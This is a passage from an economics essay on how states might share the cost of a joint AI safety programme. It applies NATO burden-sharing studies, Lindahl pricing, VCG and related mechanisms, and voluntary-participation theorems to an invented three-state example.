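The economist Todd Sandler and several co-authors have estimated each NATO ally's share of the benefits of the common defence without asking the allies, and compared it with the ally's share of military spending. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, reasoned that armed forces protect an ally's industry, people and frontiers. They therefore averaged its shares of the alliance's GDP, population and exposed borders, meaning coastlines and borders with non-members.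 They weighted the three equally because nobody can observe the allies' preferences. In 1990, France had 6.4 per cent of the estimated benefits and accounted for 8.5 per cent of the spending, while the Netherlands had 1.5 per cent of each.

Benefit-burden concordance is a match between the allies' shares of the benefits and their shares of the spending. The researchers test for it with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. They subtract each ally's benefit share from its spending share and rank the gaps by size, ignoring whether the ally paid too much or too little. They then add up the ranks separately for overpayers and underpayers. With fifteen allies the ranks sum to 120, so a perfect balance would put 60 on each side. If the smaller total is 25 or less, they conclude that spending and benefits do not match.

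Sandler and his co-authors found that NATO allies' shares of the defence burden matched their shares of the benefits in some periods but not in others. Zoroğlu's *Three Essays on Institutional Design and the Provision of Public Goods* (2025) traces their results up to 2010, and Kim and Sandler (2020) studied 2011 to 2017.

| Years tested | Did spending match the estimated benefits? |
|---|---|
| 1960 | No |
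| 1965, 1970, 1975, 1980 | Yes |
| 1985 | No |
| 1990 to 2002 | Yes |
| 2003 to 2017 | No |

Sandler and Murdoch attribute the changes to the kind of defence the allies were buying. In 1960, NATO relied on American nuclear weapons, which deterred an attack on any ally whether or not it had paid. From 1967, it planned to meet an attack with conventional forces first, and an ally with too few troops on its own border might draw an attack. So each ally had a selfish reason to pay. In 1985, the Reagan administration's military build-up gave the others more to free ride on. On this account, when the allies paid roughly in line with their benefits, it was because much of what they bought was not a public good, so those years do not show that they had agreed to something like Lindahl pricing.

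AI safety probably also provides a mix of national and shared benefits. Protecting a country's own hospitals and power stations from AI-assisted attacks is like guarding its border, and states will pay for much of that without being asked. Joint research is more like an alliance's nuclear deterrent, so voluntary payments for it are likely to be poorly matched to what each state gains.

The evidence of a match is also weaker than the repeated findings suggest, because a test on fifteen countries can easily fail to detect a real mismatch. From 1990 to 1998 the smaller rank total lay between 33 and 41, closer in every year to the threshold of 25 for finding a mismatch than to a balance of 60. American complaints about NATO were mostly about one enormous gap, but because the test uses ranks, the largest gap can contribute no more than 15 points out of 120, whatever its size.

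Economists have disputed the proxies as well. In *NATO Benefits, Burdens and Borders*, Sandler (2005) defended the use of exposed borders against a critic named Solomon. Sandler and Murdoch had added a fourth proxy, openness to trade, and found that burdens still matched benefits. NATO members have also disagreed about which spending counts as a contribution. The United States pointed to its military budget, while European allies replied that much of that budget served American interests elsewhere. In *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, Kim and Sandler (2024) therefore added foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to military spending.

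Zoroğlu studied NATO's European members from 1993 to 2022 and measured exposure by closeness to Russia instead of exposed borders. A country that borders Russia scores 3, a country separated from it by one other country scores 2, and the rest score 1. This makes some sense, but it is hard to say why Finland's exposure should be exactly three times that of France. He found that mismatches between spending and estimated benefits grew after 2004 and were larger after 2014, and that Germany, France and Britain paid more than their estimated benefits. He recommends a measure based on GDP, population and closeness to Russia, partly because it fits actual spending better than the older proxies do. Choosing a measure this way is sensible for predicting spending but not for judging it, because researchers who pick the benefit measure that best fits what countries pay will tend to conclude that countries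 pay for what they get.

### Proxies for AI and how states would attack them

A version of the NATO method for AI safety could begin with GDP and population. The third proxy would need to measure exposure to AI, which has no obvious equivalent of a border. One candidate is digital exposure, for example the share of a country's banks, hospitals and utilities that depend on internet-connected software. The following scores for A, B and C are invented.

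| Per cent of the three actors' total | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Population | 9 | 31 | 60 |
| Digital exposure | 54 | 30 | 16 |
| Average of the three | 31 | 37 | 32 |
| Lindahl share from true valuations | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Under the averaged shares, C would pay 3.2 billion dollars for a programme worth 2.3 billion to it. The population figure causes most of the distortion, because it counts a person in C as heavily as a person in A with ten times the income. Averaging only the other two figures would give A, B and C shares of 42, 40 and 18 per cent. This is closer, but B would still pay more than A believes B owes and less than A pays. Population has the same effect on R and S, where an equal average of GDP and population gives R 52 per cent of the bill instead of 87.

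Whichever proxy is used, the state it charges most can object. A could say that its banks already spend heavily on their own security, so counting connected systems overstates the danger to them. B could say that much of its GDP comes from mines and farms, which would be hard for an AI system to disrupt. C could say that its large population makes it poor rather than giving it more to protect.

For other measures, it is unclear whether a higher value means that a state benefits more from AI safety or less. Air traffic might indicate exposure to an engineered pandemic, because a disease reaches busy airports first. But a country with few flights may also have few hospital beds, and so lose more people once the disease arrives. The share of firms using AI might indicate how much a country would lose from an accident, but countries with a high share also have the most to gain from rapid progress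 and might dislike a programme that slowed it. Frontier computing power is easier to count than any of these, but it is a better measure of who creates the risk than of who benefits from reducing it.

### A climate model that computes the prices

An economic model can replace crude proxies by representing how harm reaches each region. *A model for global cooperation on climate change* (Kallio, Vehviläinen and Virta, 2023) calculates Lindahl prices for twelve world regions up to the year 2200. It uses RICE, a well-known model that links each region's emissions to warming and warming to lost output. In the paper's version, each region pays a world price for every tonne it emits and receives its own Lindahl price for every tonne the whole world emits. The regions' Lindahl prices add up to the world price.

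Kallio and colleagues also included uncertainty. In 2030 their model begins to split into four possible futures, which differ in how strongly the climate responds and how much damage warming does. One is a catastrophe with a probability of 1 per cent, and the other three are equally likely. The prices change as it becomes clear which future has arrived. A treaty on AI safety might need similarly adjustable prices, since a single serious incident could change how much every state values safety within a week.

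All the regions did better at Lindahl prices than when each chose its own emissions. The gain was worth about $10 trillion to the high-income regions together and $15 trillion to the others. Relative to income per person, it was largest for the Middle East and North Africa. The United States and most other rich regions paid more in emission charges than they received. These estimates depend heavily on how much the model discounts the future. Cutting the yearly discount rate from 3 to 1.5 per cent raised the value of a technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air from $8 trillion to $39 trillion. The economists warn against treating their results as a guide to the exact tax the world should adopt.

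Kallio and colleagues assume that regions report their preferences truthfully, arguing that no government has better private information than others about what climate change will cost it in the coming decades and centuries. This argument only partly applies to AI. A government knows little about what it would lose in a future AI catastrophe, but one that hosts a leading developer may know more than others about what the newest models can do.

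The larger obstacle is that AI has no equivalent of the RICE formula for the damage that each degree of warming does in each region. Economists can debate that formula using data on harvests and heat. A modeller could still compare regions under several hypothetical AI incidents, such as a pandemic or a banking collapse, and see whether the regions' shares change much between incidents. If the shares changed little, states would have less reason to fight over which incident was most likely.

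### A proposal to price UN contributions by benefit

States' budgets reveal something about their priorities. Shami and Lazebnik (2026), in *Cooperative Game Theory Model for Sustainable UN Financing*, used this to work out what 138 states would pay if the United Nations charged them by benefit instead of relying mostly on voluntary gifts. They inferred how much each state values ten UN bodies, including the World Health Organization and UNICEF, and its own ministries from the amounts it had given to or spent on each.

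Like the Chander-Tulkens transfers, these personal prices leave existing contributions in place and divide only the cost of what the group adds, so no state becomes worse off. In the simulation of the UN, total satisfaction rose by about 6 per cent, individual states gained between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent, and the United States and China paid slightly less than before.

Shami and Lazebnik infer the valuations from contributions. They treat a small contribution as a sign that a state cares little, but the state may simply be free riding. In the running example, where the voluntary payments are 6, 0 and 0 billion, their procedure would assign all the benefit to A. Although the method was meant to stop free riding, it would reward the states that free ride most successfully.

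Some contributions can overstate what a state is willing to pay, because they are compulsory dues that it may not want to pay. Shami and Lazebnik acknowledge that their data do not separate these dues from voluntary gifts. The formula in the simulation also gives every dollar that goes to a UN body the same value, however much money the body has. This contradicts the model's assumption that willingness to pay falls as a public good grows, so the 6 per cent gain deserves little weight.

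### What governments spend on AI safety institutes

When used as evidence of value, public budgets for AI safety have the same weakness, and they are also hard to compare because governments count different things over different periods. Some early figures are clear enough to compare. In 2023, Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 fiscal year, and Canada's 2024 budget provided C$50 million over five years for its own. The table spreads Britain's money over two years, which is a guess.

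| | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early institute funding a year (millions of dollars, approximate) | 63 | 10 | 7 |
| Share of the three countries' institute funding | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Share of the three countries' GDP in 2024 | 10% | 83% | 6% |

If GDP shares are the right benchmark, Britain paid about eight times its share and the United States about a seventh of its own. These ratios are weak evidence that the British care that much more about AI safety. The American government has other agencies that work on AI security, and it may have expected its companies to do much of the testing. Britain may also have hoped that a well-funded institute would bring it influence and attract researchers, which are private benefits.

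The larger British package of October 2026 is worth about $800 million, and Britain produces a little over 3 per cent of the world's output. If the package were Britain's yearly share of a joint world programme funded in proportion to GDP, the whole programme would cost about $24 billion a year, and the United States would owe roughly $6 billion. Much of the package protects Britain alone, so the $800 million is an upper estimate of what Britain has shown it would pay for a shared good. Even the $24 billion total is far below the amount that the United States alone should spend in most of Jones's runs, which is at least 1 per cent of its GDP, or about $290 billion, every year.

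### Asking the public

Economists often value things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers, by surveying the public. No survey appears to have measured what people in different countries would pay for AI safety. Researchers have asked AI specialists how likely a catastrophe is, and Jones cites one such survey, but those estimates don't measure how much anyone would pay to prevent one.

A survey could describe a programme and how much it would cut the risk, then ask each respondent whether she would accept a particular tax rise to pay for it. If the amount varied at random between respondents, the proportion who agreed at each amount would show how much the public was willing to pay. Ordinary respondents have less reason than a finance ministry to understate their answers, since one reply among thousands barely affects anybody's bill. However, people tend to offer similar sums for very different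 cuts in a small risk, so a programme that removed a 1-in-1,000 danger might look almost as valuable as one that removed a 1-in-100 danger. Respondents in different countries would need to hear the same description of the danger and believe it, or the survey would measure their opinions of AI as well as the value they place on safety. The question would also have to state how far the programme lowers the risk, the number Jones had to assume.

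## Misreported valuations and procedures that reward honesty

Instead of relying on proxies, an organiser could ask each government how much another dollar spent on AI safety is worth to it. In 1954 Paul Samuelson explained why the answers would be misleading. With a public good, he wrote, "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" and to pretend to care less than she does. A shopper who says she doesn't want rice goes home without any, but a state that claims not to care about AI safety still gets whatever safety the others pay for. Under Lindahl pricing, the claim also lowers the price that state is charged.

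### What each actor gains by pretending

Suppose the organiser knows that the joint programme is worth $v \ln G$ to each actor but doesn't know the values of $v$, so it asks A, B and C to report them. It takes the reports at face value. If actor $i$ reports $r_i$ and the reports add up to $R$, the organiser chooses a programme of size $R$ and charges the actor $r_i/R$ per unit, so the actor pays exactly $r_i$. Its net benefit is

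$$v_i \ln R - r_i.$$

An actor that contributed $r_i$ to a common fund would have the same net benefit. In this example, reporting a valuation of 2 therefore amounts to contributing 2 billion dollars. The table shows how well each actor could do by misreporting if the other two were honest.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True $v$ | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Net benefit from an honest report (billions) | 7.82 | 3.91 | 1.30 |
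| Most profitable report | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the programme after that report | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Net benefit from that report (billions) | 8.75 | 5.84 | 2.20 |

If all three made these reports at once, the programme would shrink to size 2 and everyone would be worse off than with honest reports. A would then want to raise its report, because at size 2 another dollar of safety is worth 3 dollars to it. The reports settle only when A reports 6, its true valuation, and the others report 0. A then pays for the whole programme, as in the voluntary outcome.

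Groves and Ledyard (1977) showed in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods* that both arrangements generally provide too little of the public good. Under what they called the naive government, people order units of the good, pay for their own orders and enjoy everyone's. Under the Lindahl government, people report how much they would pay for one more unit, given each amount that might already be provided, and the government taxes them accordingly. The two arrangements coincide for A, B and C only because each of the three reports a single number.

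### Charging each actor for its effect on the others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG mechanism, uses a different charge. The organiser again collects reports and chooses the size that gives the greatest total value after costs, which is 10 if everyone is honest. For each actor, it then works out how well the others could have done without that actor, and charges the actor the difference its presence makes to them. If $V_j(G)$ is the value that actor $j$ reports, $G^*$ is the chosen size and $W_{-i}$ is the greatest net benefit the others could have had without $i$, the charge is

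$$t_i = W_{-i} - \Big(\sum_{j \neq i} V_j(G^*) - G^*\Big).$$

Without A, the best programme for B and C has size 4 and is worth about 5.5 billion dollars to them, 1.5 billion more than it costs. At size 10, the programme is worth 9.2 billion to B and C, 0.8 billion less than its full cost. Including A turns their gain of 1.5 billion into a loss of 0.8 billion, and A pays the difference of 2.3 billion. In this example the formula simplifies to $v_i - V_{-i}\ln(10/V_{-i})$, where $V_{-i}$ is the sum of the other actors' valuations. The charges are 2.33 billion for A, 0.50 billion for B and 0.05 billion for C.

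Honesty is the best policy because of what is left after the charge. Actor $i$'s net benefit is

$$V_i(G) - t_i = \Big[V_i(G) + \sum_{j \neq i} V_j(G) - G\Big] - W_{-i}.$$

The actor's report has no effect on $W_{-i}$, so the actor wants the bracket to be as large as possible. If the actor reports its true valuation, the organiser chooses the size that makes the bracket largest. If B reported 0, it would save its charge of 0.50 billion, but the programme would shrink from 10 to 7 and be worth 1.07 billion less to B. If B reported 6, the programme would grow to 13 and be worth 0.79 billion more to B, but its charge would rise by 1.16 billion. Honesty is best for B even if the others lie, so B doesn't need to guess what they will report.

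But the charges add up to only 2.9 billion dollars and the programme costs 10 billion, so the other 7.1 billion has to come from someone else.

### Why honest reports leave a gap in the budget

*Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025) explains the gap by comparing VCG charges with Lindahl prices. In its example, Erik can write a paper at a cost of 4, and the paper is worth 3 to Paul and 2 to William. Any prices of at most 3 for Paul and 2 for William that together cover the cost are Lindahl prices, since both readers then want the paper and Erik is willing to write it. Paul's lowest Lindahl price is 2, when William pays 2, and William's lowest is 1, when Paul pays 3.

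These are also the VCG charges. Without Paul, nobody would write the paper, because William values it at only 2. With Paul, the paper costs 2 more than it is worth to William, so Paul pays 2. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that, in general, each agent's VCG charge for the efficient choice is the smallest Lindahl price that the agent could pay for it. An agent has no reason to lie if it already gets its lowest price. But Paul and William can't both get their lowest price and still cover the cost, because each one's lowest price requires the other to pay as much as he can.

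The two safeguards from the earlier example have the same problem. Together they cost 8 billion dollars and are worth 6 billion to A, 3 billion to B and 1 billion to C. The least each could pay is 4 billion for A, 1 billion for B and nothing for C. These are their VCG charges, and they total 5 billion, 3 billion less than the cost.

If Erik's cost is also private, he could exaggerate it. To remove that temptation, the VCG mechanism pays him 5, the most that Lindahl prices could bring in, and the gap grows from 1 to 2. Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that when the producer must also have a reason to be honest, the mechanism breaks even only if the efficient choice has a single set of Lindahl prices. That would happen if the paper cost 5, because Paul would have to pay 3 and William 2, and neither would gain anything from the paper.

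The proof allows a separate price for every possible version of the good, but for a programme of variable size, Lindahl prices usually mean a constant price per unit. With that restriction, each VCG charge is only a lower limit on the Lindahl payment. This is why A's VCG charge of 2.33 billion is below its Lindahl payment of 6 billion, even though the Lindahl prices of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are unique.

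Private goods do not usually have this gap. If Erik sold copies and the second cost him 2 to make, and Paul and William valued a copy at 3 and 4, each would pay a VCG charge of 2. Neither can read the other's copy, so each has to cover the cost of one.

### What no procedure can do

A cleverer truthful mechanism might seem able to collect the missing 7.1 billion. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1977 that, if nothing is known in advance about people's valuations, every truthful and efficient procedure has the form that Groves had proposed. Each actor's payment is the VCG charge plus an adjustment that can depend on the others' reports but not on its own. This can be written as

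$$\text{payment}_i = h_i(\text{the others' reports}) - (V_{-i} \ln G - G),$$

where $h_i$ can be any function. For the payments of A, B and C to add up to the cost whatever they report, the three functions must satisfy

$$h_A(r_B, r_C) + h_B(r_A, r_C) + h_C(r_A, r_B) = 2(R \ln R - R).$$

Each function on the left leaves out one report, so differentiating the left side with respect to $r_A$, then $r_B$, then $r_C$ gives zero. Differentiating the right side the same way gives $-2/R^2$, which is never zero. So no choice of functions can balance the budget for every set of reports.

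The argument also holds for most other kinds of valuations. According to *Efficient Provision of Public Goods with Endogenous Redistribution* (Anderlini and Siconolfi, 1999), Laffont and Eric Maskin proved in 1980 that the conflict remains even if a dollar matters equally to everyone. There are narrow exceptions. For example, the payments could be made to balance if each of the three actors' marginal valuations fell along a straight line whose slope the organiser knew.

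An organiser can collect enough money if it drops the guarantee that no actor ends up worse off. Suppose it first charges each actor a third of the cost, then adds a VCG charge for any effect on the others. A pays 3.96 billion, B 3.34 billion and C 3.70 billion. Each actor still does best by reporting honestly, but C pays 3.70 billion for a programme worth 2.30 billion to it. The payments also total 11 billion, a billion more than the cost, and refunding the excess in a way that depends on the reports would give the actors a reason to lie.

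Even if the organiser requires only that telling the truth be best when the others do so too, and that the budget balance on average, the procedure can still fail. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) gives an example in which two actors each have an even chance, independently of each other, of valuing a public good at 1 or at nothing, and the good costs between two thirds and 1.

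Suppose the good costs 0.8 and each of two actors independently values it at 1 or 0 with equal probability. It is worth providing if at least one actor values it, which happens three times in four, so the average cost is 0.6. An actor that values the good can claim not to. A voluntary arrangement can't charge it anything after that claim, and it still gets the good half the time, when the other actor wants it. It will therefore tell the truth only if doing so leaves it with at least 0.5 on average, which means it will pay at most 0.5 on average. Since each actor wants the good half the time, the two together pay at most 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6. At this cost, a voluntary arrangement can at best provide the good always when both actors want it and 75 per cent of the time when just one does.

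George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that as the number of participants rises, the chance that a voluntary and balanced arrangement provides the good falls to zero, even if the good is worth far more than it costs. In a large group, almost nobody's report changes the decision, so almost everyone can safely claim to value the good at nothing. Their result assumes independent valuations and a cost that rises at least in proportion to the number of participants. A research programme doesn't meet the cost condition, because it costs the same however many states join. Paying for a safeguard at every developer comes closer, if new members bring new developers.

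The assumption of independence is also doubtful for AI safety, since governments read much of the same evidence. If valuations are related, an organiser can use one actor's report to test another's. In a second version of Neeman's example, each actor thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other's valuation matches its own, and the organiser adds a bet to each actor's payment. If the good costs 0.8, an actor receives about 0.97 from the bet when the other reports no interest and pays about 1.43 when the other reports interest. An actor that doesn't value the good thinks the other probably doesn't either, so it expects to gain from the bet, which compensates it for taking part.

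The bet can be larger than the cost of the good, and it fails if the two actors coordinate their reports. It also requires the organiser to infer an actor's valuation from what the actor expects of others. Neeman shows that if two actors can have the same expectations but different valuations, both the free-riding problem and Mailath and Postlewaite's result return. A finance minister and a defence minister who expect the same thing of other countries could easily disagree about how much safety is worth to their own country.

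### Settling for an equilibrium

Economists have also designed procedures that balance the budget and reach the efficient size when every actor does its best given what the others are doing. This incentive is weaker than the VCG mechanism's because each actor needs to know or guess the others' messages, and the result isn't guaranteed until they settle on an equilibrium.

In the procedure that Groves and Ledyard proposed, each actor sends a number, which may be negative, for the amount it wants to add to the programme. The size of the programme is the sum of the numbers. Each actor pays a fixed share of the cost and an extra charge that rises as its number moves away from the others'. It also receives a rebate that rises with the disagreement between the others. For three actors, with messages $m_i$, $m_j$ and $m_k$ and a fixed share $s_i$, the payment is

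$$s_i G + \frac{\gamma}{2}\left[\frac{2}{3}\left(m_i - \frac{m_j + m_k}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{(m_j - m_k)^2}{2}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how heavily the procedure penalises deviation. The extra charges and rebates always cancel out, as long as there are at least three actors.

If the fixed shares are equal and $\gamma$ is 1, A sends 3.6, B sends 3.3 and C sends 3.1, which add up to 10. At these numbers, another dollar of safety would cost A 33 cents through its fixed share and 27 cents through the extra charge. The total of 60 cents is what the dollar is worth to A, so A has no reason to change its number. For B and C, too, another dollar would cost each of them what it is worth to them. The programme's size is efficient, but A pays $3.38 billion, B pays $3.27 billion and C pays $3.35 billion. A therefore pays far less than its Lindahl payment, and C pays more than the programme is worth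 to it.

Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker later designed procedures whose equilibrium gives the Lindahl payments themselves. In Walker's, each actor again sends a number $r_i$ and the size is the sum. The payments are

$$\text{A: } \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + r_C - r_B\right)G, \qquad \text{B: } \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + r_A - r_C\right)G, \qquad \text{C: } \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + r_B - r_A\right)G.$$

An actor's price depends only on the others' numbers, so it can't lower its price by asking for less. Its own number only lets it choose the size it wants at that price. The prices always add up to one dollar, and in equilibrium all three actors want the same size, so this is a Lindahl equilibrium. C cares least about safety but sends the highest number, 3.43, while A sends 3.40 and B sends 3.17. The resulting prices are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C.

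These prices are very sensitive to the numbers participants send. If B sent 3.27 instead of 3.17, A's price would fall to 50 cents and C's would rise to 20 cents. A would then want a programme of size 12 and C one of size 5. Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, tested Walker's procedure on students at the University of Arizona, along with two that the economists Kim and Chen had designed to be more stable. In those two, participants also predict the total and pay more if they are wrong. Nine groups of three played 40 rounds of each procedure. The table covers the last ten rounds.

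| | Walker | Kim | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from the public good, out of a possible 243 | 100 | 186 | 189 |
| Participants who would have done better with no public good | 28% | 6% | 43% |
| Average budget surplus or shortfall | 0 | 43 | 947 |

Walker's procedure never settled down, though its budget always balanced. Chen's came closest to its equilibrium, but the charges that moved participants toward it were very large. None of the three procedures led participants to the Lindahl payments. In earlier experiments, the Groves-Ledyard procedure came near its equilibrium for some settings of the penalty. Groves and Ledyard did not claim that their procedure would be practical to use directly.

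Anderlini and Siconolfi go further by letting a government choose the cost shares. Participants say how much they want to add to the public good and how income should be redistributed among the others, and in equilibrium this redistribution makes the chosen shares Lindahl shares. It would be hard to persuade states to accept this. For the three states with identical tastes and incomes of 600, 300 and 100 billion dollars, equal shares would become Lindahl shares only if the incomes became equal. The richest state would have to give up about 267 billion for the sake of a 10 billion programme.

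### A handful of large states

A world programme for AI safety would probably have only a few big funders, so any funder that claimed to value it at nothing would risk a much smaller programme. But a few governments could also coordinate their reports much more easily than thousands of taxpayers could.

Suppose B and C agree to overstate their valuations under the VCG mechanism, with B reporting 4 instead of 3 and C reporting 2 instead of 1. The programme grows to size 12. B's net benefit rises by 0.29 billion dollars and C's by 0.06 billion. A gains too, because it gets a larger programme for a smaller charge. Whoever covers the deficit loses, because it rises from 7.1 to 9.2 billion.

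Under Walker's procedure, B and C could exploit A instead, since together they control the price A pays. If they set it at 1.50 dollars per dollar of safety, A would ask for a programme of size 4 and pay 6 billion for it, and B and C would share the extra 2 billion. Their combined net benefit would rise from 5.2 to 7.5 billion. A would be left with 2.3 billion, less than half of what it gets in the voluntary outcome.

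There is no world treasury to cover the VCG deficit. If A paid it, B and C would still have no reason to lie, but A's net benefit would fall to 4.4 billion, below the 4.75 billion it gets by acting alone. If the three split the deficit equally, B could raise its net benefit from 4.0 to 5.2 billion by falsely reporting a valuation of 0, because a smaller programme has a smaller deficit. A wealthy foundation could cover a small deficit, but this one is 71 per cent of the cost, and a donor willing to give that much could fund the programme directly.

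A mechanism that rewards honesty in one year may not do so if anyone uses the reports afterwards. Suppose the organiser ran the VCG mechanism once to learn states' valuations and charged Lindahl prices based on those reports from then on. If A reported 2 instead of 6, it would lose 1.1 billion in the first year because the programme would be smaller, but it would gain about 0.9 billion in every later year from its lower Lindahl payment. Governments might also fear that rivals would study their reports for clues about what their AI developers had discovered.

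Repeated dealings can also discourage misreporting. A government that claimed to care little about AI safety while spending heavily to protect its own banks from AI attacks would have to explain the contradiction to partners it needed for other agreements. But it could answer that it doubts the larger dangers, and its partners might be unable to tell whether the doubt was real.

These procedures all assume that each actor knows its own valuation, and their payment rules can't correct an honest mistake about it. To use the VCG mechanism, a government would have to put a value on a programme of every plausible size, including sizes far from anything it has tried. Jones's estimates for the United States ranged from zero to well over a tenth of GDP. A government could reasonably report its average estimate. In the running example, an actor that thought its $v$ was equally likely to be 4 or 8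 would do best to report 6, since its net benefit is linear in $v$. But in practice the figure would come out of an argument between ministries, and a new government might report something quite different.

### How much proxies can help

Proxies reduce the problem because a state can't change its share by changing its report. Averaging GDP and digital exposure gave A, B and C shares of 42, 40 and 18 per cent. If the organiser fixed those shares in advance, the reports would be needed only to decide the size of the programme.

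The organiser could then add a VCG charge for each actor's effect on the others. A would pay 4.51 billion dollars, B 4.08 billion and C 1.84 billion. The programme would be the efficient size, and each actor would do best by reporting its valuation honestly. Each would also be better off than with no programme, which was not true for C under equal shares. The payments would total 10.43 billion, 0.43 billion more than the programme costs. The excess would have to leave the group, and could go to a cause that none of the three cared about.

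A simpler procedure would be to vote on the programme's size and choose the middle request. At those shares, A wants a size of 14.3, B 7.5 and C 5.6, so the group would choose 7.5. Nobody could gain by misreporting. A, for example, wants a larger programme but could change the result only by asking for less than 7.5, which would make it smaller. The payments would cover the cost exactly. The programme would be too small, but the loss of 0.38 billion in total net benefit is slightly less than the 0.43 billion in VCG charges that would leave the group.

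The vote works this well because B's request happens to be fairly close to 10. If shares were based on income alone, the middle request would be B's 6, and choosing it would cost the group 1.1 billion. The vote also doesn't reflect how strongly A wants a larger programme. Even so, most governments would understand it immediately, and it needs no outside payer.

Under fixed shares, states can still argue about which proxies to use, and can sometimes alter the data. GDP is fairly safe from manipulation. A state that cut its share of a 10 billion dollar programme by one percentage point would save 100 million dollars, and no government would shrink its economy for that. Digital exposure is easier to manipulate if each state counts its own connected hospitals and power stations.

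## Why states may stay out even when valuations are known

Suppose every government's valuation is public, so none can gain by misreporting it. An organiser announces a safety programme costing $10 billion a year, with Lindahl payments of $6 billion for state A, $3 billion for B and $1 billion for C. Nobody disputes these figures, but a sovereign state can refuse to sign, whereas a taxpayer would have to pay.

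### What a group could achieve on its own

The core is the set of agreements that no group of one or more states could improve on by leaving and using only its own resources. The table compares what each possible group would get by leaving with what its members get at Lindahl prices.

| Group that leaves | Programme it would fund (billions) | Net benefit on its own | Net benefit at Lindahl prices |
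|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.75 | 7.82 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 | 3.91 |
| C | none | 0 | 1.30 |
| A and B | 9 | 10.78 | 11.72 |
| A and C | 7 | 6.62 | 9.12 |
| B and C | 4 | 1.55 | 5.21 |

Every group does worse on its own, so the Lindahl agreement lies in the core. Foley (1970), in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*, established that this holds for Lindahl outcomes in general. The reasoning resembles the earlier argument that Lindahl outcomes are efficient. Suppose a group $S$ could leave and fund a programme of size $G'$ that all its members preferred. Each member could have had $G'$ at its own Lindahl price and turned it down, so its new payment $g_i'$ must be less than $p_i G'$. Adding up the payments gives

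$$\sum_{i \in S} g_i' < G' \sum_{i \in S} p_i \le G',$$

so the group could not cover the cost of its own programme.

The last step requires that nobody outside the group has a negative price. State D, which the programme harmed, had a price of $-0.25$, and the prices of A, B and C added up to 1.25. The combined net benefit of A, B and C is 10.8 billion dollars if they compensate D, but 13.0 billion if they drop D and run the programme without it. The states that pay compensation under a Lindahl agreement can therefore gain by leaving it together.

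The core also contains many other agreements, in which A pays anything from 2.3 to 9.1 billion dollars. With private goods, the core narrows towards the market outcome as the number of traders grows, but in 1972 the economist Thomas Muench showed with an example that with a public good it need not narrow to the Lindahl outcome.

### Leaving without losing the programme

As Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2015) note in *Equity as a Prerequisite for Stability of Cooperation*, the core assumes that states that leave expect the rest to contribute nothing, so that they get only the safety they provide themselves. But if B left, A would still pay for a programme of size 6. B would then have a net benefit of 5.38 billion dollars, not the 0.30 billion it would have if A contributed nothing.

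| Net benefit (billions of dollars a year) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sign at Lindahl prices | 7.82 | 3.91 | 1.30 |
| Nobody signs (voluntary outcome) | 4.75 | 5.38 | 1.79 |
| The other two sign and this one stays out | 8.32 | 5.84 | 2.20 |

B and C each prefer no agreement to this one, and each would do best if the other two signed without it. Even A does slightly better as the only outsider, since B and C would fund a programme of size 4 that costs A nothing.

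A has less reason to stay out than it seems. At size 4, another dollar of safety is worth 1.50 dollars to A, so A would add 2 billion dollars of its own. B and C can foresee that A will bring the total up to 6 anyway, so they have no reason to pay anything, and A ends up with 4.75 billion. Staying out helps A only if it can convince B and C that it will spend nothing on a danger it cares about more than they do.

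### Why almost nobody joins

Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, modeled this choice as a two-stage game. Each actor first decides whether to join. Those who join then reach the Lindahl outcome among themselves, while those who stay out pay nothing and still benefit from whatever the members provide. For the same logarithmic valuations as in the running example, they proved that, however many actors there are, at least one does better by staying out when all the others join.

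In that case a member pays exactly its own $v$, whoever else has joined. If $R$ is the sum of all the valuations and $R_{-i}$ is the sum without actor $i$, joining costs the actor $v_i$ and brings it extra safety worth $v_i \ln(R/R_{-i})$. So it gains only if

$$\ln\frac{R}{R_{-i}} > 1,$$

which means that its membership must make the programme more than 2.72 times as large. Only an actor with over 63 per cent of the combined valuation can do that. A has 60 per cent. If we check every possible membership for A, B and C, the only stable one is A by itself, which is the voluntary outcome again.

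The result is nearly as bleak when willingness to pay depends on income, as it does with Cobb-Douglas satisfaction. Saijo and Yamato show that the state that would contribute least stays out unless it wants to spend about 80 per cent of its income on the good in a group of three, or 97 per cent in a group of ten. The three states with incomes of 600, 300 and 100 billion dollars wanted to spend 1 per cent of their incomes on it.

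These results assume that outsiders cannot contribute at all, which is more realistic for small states than for large ones. Under the same assumption, A would refuse to take part even in ordinary voluntary giving, because B would then fund a programme of size 3 by itself and A would get 6.59 billion dollars from it instead of 4.75 billion. A real government in A's position would probably end up contributing. B and C would not be tempted to contribute after staying out, because another dollar of safety is worth less than a dollar to them in any programme that A helps to fund.

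A less ambitious arrangement may attract more members. Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, found that when joining is optional, participation can be more likely under plain voluntary contributions than under an arrangement that would be efficient if everyone joined.

### When Lindahl prices beat no agreement for everyone

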